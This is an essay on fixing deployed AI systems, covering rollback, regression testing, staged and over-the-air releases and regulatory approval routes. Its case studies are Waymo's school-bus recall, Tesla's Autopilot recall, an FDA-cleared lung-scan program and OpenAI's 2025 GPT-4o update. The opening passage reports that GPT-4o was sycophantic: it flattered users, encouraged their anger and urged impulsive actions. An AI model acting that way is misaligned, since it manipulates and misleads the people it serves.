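OpenAI had a simpler option after it released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

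Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. This was a kind of interim restriction, because it limited the faulty version's behaviour while leaving it running. The next day, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the previous version was easy because the update had caused the problem, the previous version had been serving the same users only days before, and the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so nobody had to install anything. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a delay of three or four days exposed a huge number of people to the problem. The rollback also removed only the sycophancy that the update had added, not any that was already there.

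Going back to an older version offers no protection if that version has the same weakness. Waymo's flood recall covered driving systems produced since March 2022, which suggests that the company had no unaffected version to go back to. By contrast, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits Waymo's school-bus recall to software released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November, so an earlier release might have avoided that problem.

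Restoring earlier software can also bring back problems that engineers have already repaired. In November 2026, Waymo could have restored the freeway software it used before June, but vehicles running that software had driven into construction zones in the spring. The same trade-off can arise with less visible problems. Suppose an update to the hypothetical fleet repairs ten insufficiencies, each of which causes one hazardous encounter per 10 million miles, and introduces one that causes an encounter every million miles. Restoring the earlier version would leave the total rate of hazardous encounters unchanged.

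The conditions in which the old version worked may also have changed. A network trained on pictures from one camera may work badly with its replacement, and old driving software may not be able to read a new map format. A hospital that restores last year's diagnostic model may have since bought scanners on which the model has never been tested. Engineers can keep rollback usable by regularly running each stored version on recent recordings and current hardware, and by removing any version that no longer passes from the list of fallbacks.

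## Repairing the AI system and checking the repair

Restrictions and rollbacks are mostly temporary measures, and engineers eventually have to change the AI system itself. Much of the work is checking the new version, because it may not solve the problem, or may solve it but make something else worse.

### Making the old version fail again

Before changing anything, engineers try to reproduce the error. If the car saved its sensor data, they can replay the recording through the software version the car was running. If that version misses the stop sign again, they can use the same recording to test the new version.

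Some errors appear in only some replays, because small differences in timing affect which pictures the network processes. Suppose the old version misses the sign in 30 of 100 replays. A new version that was no better would pass a single replay 70% of the time, but ten in a row only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

A recording also doesn't change when the car behaves differently. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, every later picture shows the road from a place the car would not have reached. To test the whole manoeuvre, engineers have to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

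To find the cause, developers change one thing at a time. For example, they can give the decision-making software a correct detection and see whether the car stops. If it doesn't, training on more pictures of foggy signs will not solve the problem. Abbaspour and colleagues organise the search with a cause tree, which starts from the hazard and branches into possible causes. Each cause gets its own test scenarios and a required level of confidence. In their example, a car offers hands-off driving on the wrong road, and a possible cause is something the network learned badly. They specified a remedy outside the network, requiring the car to use diverse kinds of sensing to confirm that it is within its operational design domain (ODD).

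### Data, model, rule or specification

Engineers have four main kinds of repair, which they can combine:

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The network has seen too few examples of a condition | It gets worse at something else |
| A changed model | More examples do not help, perhaps because the network shrinks pictures until distant signs disappear | Most earlier test results no longer apply |
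| An added rule | Engineers can state the right behaviour exactly | The rule conflicts with another one |
| A changed specification | The system did what engineers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing | Other parts of the car still rely on the old specification |

For Hawkins's sign detector, a rule could make the car approach every mapped stop sign slowly in fog. Engineers could write and test that rule while still collecting foggy pictures for retraining.

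Engineers need to choose the proportion of new pictures carefully when they retrain the network. If they add 500 foggy pictures to the existing 52,000, fog makes up less than 1% of the data and the network may hardly learn from it. If they show the network each new picture 20 times as often as each old one, foggy pictures make up 16% of the training examples, and the network may start to detect signs in any grey smudge.

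Engineers also have to keep some real cases out of the training data. A network can memorise the recording that prompted the repair, so passing a test on that recording proves little. Suppose the fleet has 40 recordings of signs in fog, and engineers train on 30 and test on the other ten. Even if the network passes all ten, it could fail on up to 26% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. Engineers can create more tests by artificially varying the recordings, but these tests cover only the differences they thought to include.

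### Two hundred new errors

Now suppose engineers run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 cases, and errors fall from 1,000 to 700:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 98,800 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 500 | 500 |

An update to a car's AI system might repair 500 errors but introduce 200 new ones, raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.3%. An update that repaired 300 errors and introduced none would have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the 200 regressions. If each new error is three times as likely to injure someone as each repaired one, the update makes the car more dangerous, because 200 × 3 is more than 500. Regressions can also surprise people, such as remote staff, who have learned where the old version tends to fail.

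Yan and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They called a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, so the negative flip rate in the example is 0.2%. Their training method penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a weight of α on pictures the old model got wrong and a larger weight, α + β, on those it got right. This pushes the new model harder to keep the old model's correct answers than its mistakes, which reduces negative flips but does not rule them out.

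Regressions were still reaching the public in 2025, including OpenAI's sycophantic update and Waymo driving software that got worse at waiting for school buses.

A manufacturer might respond by keeping a list of dangerous cases and rejecting any update that fails one the previous version handled correctly. With 2,000 cases on the list and a negative flip rate of 0.2%, even a good update would produce about four regressions, and fewer than one update in 50 would pass. Engineers will usually have to examine each regression and decide whether to retrain again, add a rule or accept it.

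### Running silently beside the old version

Replays and simulations cover only situations that engineers have recorded or invented. To test the new version in other situations without endangering anyone, engineers can run it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where the old version keeps control. The car saves a recording when the two versions disagree.

If the original and repaired versions disagree once every 1,000 miles, the hypothetical fleet produces 200 recordings a day. Some will show repairs and others regressions, and engineers can sort them without knowing in advance what to look for.

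Silent running misses errors that both versions make, because the versions do not disagree. When the new version decides to change lanes, the car stays in its lane, so, as with a replay, nobody learns how the manoeuvre would have ended. Silent running also provides few tests of rare conditions. The fleet meets the condition that prompted the repair about once every five days, so a month of silent running tests the new version on it about six times. Even if the new version handles all six correctly, it could still fail 39% of the time.

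### Releasing in stages

After silent running, a manufacturer can let the new version control a few cars, then more. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 cars use it for one week and 100 use it the next, driving 154,000 miles in total.

If the update introduces a hazardous error that occurs once per 100,000 miles, there is a 79% chance that it appears during those two weeks. Had the whole fleet received the update at once, the error would have occurred twice a day. If the error occurs once per million miles, the chance that it appears in the two weeks is only 14%. A staged release therefore limits the harm from common regressions but does not catch most rare ones.

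A staged rollout works better when the first cars to receive the repair are chosen by where they drive. A repair for fog should go first to cars in foggy areas, but also to some cars elsewhere, because a regression might appear only in snow or strong sun.

Staging also leaves the other cars unrepaired for longer. An operator can reduce the effect of this delay by lifting the interim restriction on each car once it sends confirmation that the repair is installed.

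### Two stored versions

Manufacturers can send new software to cars over the air, through a wireless connection. A common design gives the car's computer two storage areas, so that it always has a complete version to fall back on:

1. The car downloads the new version into the unused area while it continues to run the old one.
2. It checks the file's digital signature, which only someone with the manufacturer's secret key can produce. It also checks that the version suits its hardware and maps.
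3. Once parked, it restarts with the new version.
4. It tests itself. If the test fails, it restarts with the old version.

Checking an update's signature does not by itself stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a genuine signature and a known security hole, so a well-protected car also refuses older versions. This would block a legitimate rollback too, unless the manufacturer can sign an order allowing the car to return to a specific older version.

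The self-test in step 4 catches a corrupted file or a program that will not start, but not a functional insufficiency. A network that starts normally but misreads signs will pass the test, so the decision to revert has to be based on field monitoring.

### Room for a repair that nobody has planned

An update can change the software but not the computer that runs it. Suppose the car must process each set of camera images within 100 milliseconds and the original network takes 60. Engineers can install a new network that takes 90 milliseconds, but not one that takes 120. They also can't test the 90-millisecond network by running it alongside the original on the same processor without letting it control the car, because the two together need 150 milliseconds. The manufacturer has to test the new version on recordings instead, or on a few cars with a second computer.

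Sensors set a harder limit, because training cannrecover a sign that left no trace in the picture. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a related problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. In the crashes that the regulator reviewed, the system either did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In each crash, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and NHTSA wants to know which cars are compatible with the update. For incompatible cars, the manufacturer would have to replace hardware, restrict the function or leave the risk in place.

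Nobody knows before release how much spare capacity a later repair will need. Spare computing power is probably easier to justify than a second type of sensor, because it also allows silent running. The sensor costs more, but it can allow repairs to problems that would otherwise need a permanent restriction.

### How an update taught robotaxis to pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped and then drove on too early. The recall filing that Waymo submitted to NHTSA gives this sequence:

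| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo produces the first affected software release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
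| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the repair in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

The cars could recognise the buses and had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on to get out of the way.

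By Waymo's account, an update introduced this behaviour because a new prediction method interacted badly with an older part of the system. Tests of the prediction method alone could have missed the problem. Waymo changed the cars' priorities so that staying still for a school bus outranks getting out of its way. Training the cars on more pictures of school buses would not have helped.

The update may not have caused every violation. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin's school district filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in its filing, the earliest from 25 September, so at least seven of the district's cases are missing from Waymo's count.

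### Violations after the repair

According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. These violations are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may have had the old software.

Later cases are harder to explain that way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

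*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes one of these cases. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on the other side of the road. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

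This error had a different cause from the one in the recall, so the repair could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing it. A more general safeguard would make a "go" harder to obtain than a "wait". If the car's cameras detect a stop arm and the remote worker denies it, the car could stay stopped and refer the question to another person. An unnecessary wait delays the car by a minute or two, but wrongly driving on could kill a child.

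On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

The weekly rate of violations may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the repair had lasted almost a year. If there had been 40 violations in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. The real totals are not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing.

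Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in about 12 school weeks and then five in about six, so the rate roughly halved. But if the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would still have occurred by chance about 14% of the time. The figures therefore neither confirm nor refute an improvement, and they do not account for any change in how much Waymo's cars drove.

Waymo was more confident. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the repaired cars did better around school buses than human drivers and declined to suspend service in school districts. Bot Mutiny quotes a November 2026 statement in which Waymo added that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure, since Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring and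 no citation followed. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Crashes after Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla sent out a software update with five main changes:

- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is less likely to think that Autopilot is still steering.
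- Autopilot demanded more attention from drivers as they approached traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.
- On some models, warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in April 2024. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the regulator listed 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Their mix closely matches the mix of crashes that had led to the recall:

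| Type of crash | Before the recall | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver accidentally overrode the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

If the update had almost eliminated one type of crash without affecting the others, the mix of crash types should have changed. The similarity suggests that the update did not do this, although 20 crashes are too few to rule out a moderate reduction in one type. The percentages also don't show whether crashes became less common overall, because preventing half of each type would leave them unchanged.

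NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the repair. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new versions. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving. An optional repair helps only the drivers who choose it. If the setting prevented 80% of the relevant crashes when it was on, but only a quarter of drivers used it, it would prevent 20% of those crashes overall.

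Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it. A manufacturer may have good reasons to adjust a repair, such as too many needless warnings, but after each adjustment the earlier evidence applies to a slightly different system. Tesla had also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes without making them part of the recall. NHTSA said in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that it would examine why.

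By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't measure whether the update prevents crashes. NHTSA had given no public notice of closing or escalating the inquiry by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the inquiry began.

NHTSA can settle such questions faster when the possible harm is small. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed an investigation of a feature for moving the car remotely. Tesla had updated the software to better detect obstacles and camera blockages, and the incidents had been rare and minor, with no airbag deployments.

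### How to test a repair in the field

Testing whether a repair works on the road requires counting the opportunities to fail as well as the failures. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. It asked Waymo for a more specific figure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

Encounters with the triggering condition are a better measure of a repair than miles driven. By the rule of three, the invented fleet needs about three million event-free miles, or 15 days of driving, to show that the hazardous event happens less than once per million miles. But if the cars meet the triggering condition only once per million miles, the event was no more frequent than that even before the repair. The fleet would meet the condition about three times in those 15 days, and a repair that fails in most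 encounters could get through three of them by luck.

To show with 95% confidence that the repair works in at least 90% of encounters, engineers need 29 encounters without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The fleet would take about 145 days to collect them.

Developers can often get evidence sooner by testing where the condition is common. If ten cars with trained drivers followed school bus routes and each met ten stopped buses a day, there would be 300 encounters in three days. If there were no failures, that would put the failure rate below 1% per encounter. The figure would apply to those buses and roads, so a good test would spread the cars across several cities and include awkward positions. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's original investigation, for example, the car came out of a side street and turned across the front of a bus.

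Engineers can also measure something that happens more often than the hazardous event. If the sign detector recognises a sign too late once every 1,000 miles, 100 cars with the old version would do so about 140 times in a week. If 100 cars with the repair did so only 70 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The comparison is fairest when the operator picks the first cars to get the repair at random and compares both groups over the same week, so that weather and school holidays affect them equally. Such a comparison is now difficult for Tesla's recall because the few cars without the update may belong to owners who drive differently from everyone else.

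An interim restriction removes the opportunities to test a repair in the restricted conditions. If the invented fleet stays out of fog, its driving will provide no evidence about the fog repair, whether it covers three million miles or 300 million. Waymo's weeks of keeping its cars off freeways likewise provided no evidence about whether they had learned to avoid closed lanes. If the company had agreed to keep its cars off the road while Austin's children were travelling to and from school, the children would have been safer from this error, but the repair would have gone largely untested in traffic.

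The operator therefore has to reintroduce the condition deliberately. Trained drivers can take the repaired cars into fog first, while engineers count each time a driver has to intervene as a failure. A few driverless cars can then drive at low speed in light fog, with the restriction still in place for the rest. Before the first drive, the operator should decide how many encounters with fog it needs and which result would lead it to restore the full restriction. Otherwise, it will be tempted to dismiss the first failure as an isolated case.

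## Getting a changed system approved

A repair that passes the manufacturer's own tests may still need a regulator's approval. The system stays in use with its known insufficiency while the manufacturer waits, but releasing the repair without waiting means that nobody outside the company checks whether it has made something else worse.

Whether waiting for a review is more dangerous than skipping it depends partly on the restrictions already in place. The invented fleet meets its hazardous condition every five days, so a 90-day review would allow 18 more encounters. Suppose one update in ten contains a serious regression that a review would catch, and that without a review it would cause two hazardous errors a day for 30 days. Skipping the review would then cause an average of 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6 errors, so immediate release looks safer. But if an interim restriction already prevents 90% of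 the encounters, only 1.8 would occur during the review, and waiting is safer. A manufacturer that can restrict its cars remotely can therefore accept a slower and more careful approval.

The main legal routes handle this trade-off very differently. Some rely on a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements.

| Route | What may change without new approval | Evidence due | Monitoring required | Who can stop operation |
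|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices with a change plan | Changes that the authorised plan describes | Results that meet the plan's own test protocol | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The manufacturer, or the regulator if the device could cause serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes that are not "substantial" | A new conformity assessment after a substantial change | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | The provider or national authorities |
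| UN vehicle rules | Updates that do not affect an approved system | Records of every update, and an extended approval where one is needed | Continuous monitoring of automated driving, under a regulation not yet in force | Approval authorities can withdraw an approval, and national law governs cars already sold |
| US vehicle law | Anything, because no approval comes before sale | A report on the defect and its remedy | Reports on how many cars have the repair, and on crashes of automated cars | The federal regulator can order a recall, and states can suspend permits |
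| EU aviation | Minor changes, which an approved design company can sign off itself | Proof that a major change meets the certification requirements | Reports of safety occurrences | The aviation regulator can ground aircraft |

### Permission in advance for a program that reads lung scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes generally need a follow-on submission. In 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan as an alternative. A manufacturer describes future changes in the plan when it first seeks authorisation, and can make them without a new submission if the FDA accepts the plan.

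The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Fibresolve, a program from the American company IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans and helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

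The change added a second neural network that takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as input, as well as the scan. The program combines the two networks' outputs. If any of the extra information is missing, the program falls back to the first version.

The test protocol required the new version to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program clears. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the old one, meaning that the confidence interval for the difference on each measure had to exclude a loss of ten percentage points or more. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

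The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The new version passed, so the company could release it without a new submission. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published figures imply that the update corrected eight errors but introduced two new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

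The protocol can catch a large deterioration but not a small one. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. If the new version had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and the new version would still have passed. Comparing every update with the originally authorised version, as this protocol did, at least prevents a series of small losses from adding up unnoticed.

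Non-inferiority is also the wrong test for a safety repair, because a repair has to improve something. The test patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. If a scanner introduced in 2024 caused the network to miss the disease, a repair could pass this test without working, because the test contains no scans from that scanner. A protocol for repairs should require new cases collected under the conditions that caused the problem, and a clear improvement on them.

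A manufacturer can describe the form of a repair before anyone has found the problem. For example, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new scanner models, with the same type of network, the same medical purpose and a fixed set of tests. That would cover many undiscovered weaknesses, but not all of them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unlimited replacement of the model.

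The FDA's rules on monitoring AI systems are weaker than its rules on changing them. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, the agency's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation, which is not a reportable event. A hospital whose scan reader gets slightly worse each year might never have an incident to report. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for detecting drift, but because the guidance is a draft, it does not oblige manufacturers to have such a plan.

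### What counts as a substantial change in Europe

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its main safety requirements to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

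Article 43 explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Most networks in safety-critical products do not learn in use. Their developers retrain them and release new versions, so they would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which also leaves out planned changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. An authority could therefore consider a plan too vague even if the company followed it exactly.

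The amount of outside scrutiny in a new assessment depends on the product. Providers of job-screening software carry out the assessment themselves, while medical devices go through the procedure in medical device law, which often involves an independent body.

A change that is harmless to one system can also cause harm through another that uses its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with a chain of AI systems from different companies. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first company recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other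 two systems were tuned to the old scores. If some patients move from "high risk" to "low risk", the unchanged ward alarm system becomes less sensitive for them.

The first update would probably not count as a substantial modification, and the other systems have not changed, so the Act might not require anyone to reassess the combination. A sensible precaution would be for the first company to publish both scores for a few weeks so that the hospital can compare their effects before it switches.

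These rules are not yet fully in force. The Act began to apply in general on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as job screening, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

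Under the Omnibus, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It must then meet all of them, so it might put off a repair that needs a new network, although medical device law would still oblige it to deal with a serious danger. The regulation does not define how large a change must be to count as significant. A clear exemption for narrow safety repairs would remove this incentive to delay.

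Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into its vehicle and aviation laws instead.

### Approval before release, or judgement afterwards

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a car model needs approval before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, extends this system to software updates. It requires the manufacturer to have a process for managing updates, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years at a time. For each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether it affects any system that needed approval, as a change to automated lane keeping might. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

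The regulation also requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if a wireless update fails. These requirements apply to the update process, so a company can meet all of them and still release a network that reads road signs badly.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a newer regulation, which deals with the driving performance of automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system throughout the product's life and will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation relies more on this monitoring and on the manufacturer's safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

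That emphasis suits undiscovered insufficiencies, because a fixed test can include only known problems. But it makes the regulator rely more on the manufacturer's data, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record the failure.

The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets similar requirements for countries outside the approval system, but each country has to put it into its own law first.

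Both texts leave gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists subjects for later work, including system updates, in-service monitoring and remote assistance. The omission of remote assistance is notable after the San Francisco blackout. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director welcomed the rules but considered them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

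The United States has no approval stage to delay a repair, because manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal law includes defects in performance in its definition of a defect, so a car can be defective even if every part works as its designers intended. Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must provide a remedy free of charge, which can be a software update.

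This makes repairs fast, and Waymo finished one before it had filed the recall. But NHTSA judges a repair only after it is on the road, so the public is in effect taking part in the test. The judgement can take years, as NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot update shows. American law therefore depends heavily on good field data, and on someone having the power to restrict operation if the repair fails. In California, the state regulator has that power over driverless cars.

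### Aircraft and frozen models

Aviation is the most cautious of these fields. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies a change as major, rather than minor, if it could appreciably affect an aircraft's safety, and major changes need the agency's approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that stop learning before approval, so a retrained network is a new design even if its code is unchanged. Under the paper, companies should also decide in advance which data to record so that they can keep checking safety in service.

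In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and opened it for comment until February 2026. The Digital Omnibus supports this separate path for aviation by requiring the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the existing certification system.

Freezing the model makes the approval meaningful, because the network in the aircraft is the one the agency assessed. But a weakness found in service may then persist for a long time, so the aircraft needs fallbacks and operating limits that can contain it without changing the network.

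### What recalls of medical devices reveal

Most makers of AI devices do not use change plans to get the FDA's permission in advance. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports this finding from Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who called the low use a "missed opportunity". According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, 10.2% of new AI device clearances in 2025 included a change plan. One likely reason is that a company must decide what it will want to change before seeing the device in use.

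Problems often appear soon after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that took the FDA's most common route to market. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

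Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted devices rather than recalls. They found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The two studies drew on the same public list, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Both studies suggest that earlier clinical testing helps, but they disagree about how much. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found a similar difference in their raw figures, where 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But when they adjusted for other device features, a typical device's estimated risk of recall in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty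 around both figures was far larger than the gap between them.

Much of the raw difference may therefore reflect the kind of device. Products that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. Many of the problems users reported concerned how people used a device, and a clinical study might not have revealed those. Neither study compared devices with and without change plans, so they don't show whether the plans make updates safer.

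### Which repairs should go first

Fast approval is easy to argue for when the danger is known and the repair is narrow, because every day of review exposes people to an error that the manufacturer already knows how to prevent. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without good change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Slow approval may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since each discovery starts an expensive procedure.

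However, repairs are also a common source of problems. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls. If safety repairs were approved faster, companies would also have a reason to label ordinary updates as safety repairs. A manufacturer under pressure to end a damaging restriction is also poorly placed to judge whether its own repair works.

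Whether an update needs approval before release probably depends on whether it makes the system more cautious or lets it do more. If an update only makes a car slow down sooner in fog, the worst likely result is some needless braking, so the manufacturer could release it immediately and send the evidence later. If an update lets the car return to foggy motorways, approval should come first.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would also work well for urgent repairs. A regulator could allow a repair for 90 days, provided that it contains no other changes, the old version remains available and the manufacturer reports every encounter with the triggering condition. If the manufacturer did not supply the data, the restriction would return automatically. Ninety days might still be too short for a rare condition, because the hypothetical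 fleet would encounter it only about 18 times, and 18 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%.

### Rechecking the assurance argument

Whatever the legal route, engineers have to work out which parts of the old safety case still hold. They start from the component that changed and trace every claim that relies on it. Suppose they retrain Hawkins's sign detector on foggy pictures:

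| Claim in the argument | After the repair |
|---|---|
| The network detects a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Needs new tests, in clear weather as well as fog |
| The runtime monitor catches 90% of the network's errors | Needs new tests, because the new network makes different errors |
| The computer processes each picture in time | Probably holds if the network is the same size, and is quick to measure |
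| The car can stop from 30 miles an hour within 18 metres on a dry road | Holds, because the brakes have not changed |
| The engineers have identified the conditions in which the network performs badly | Was false before the repair |

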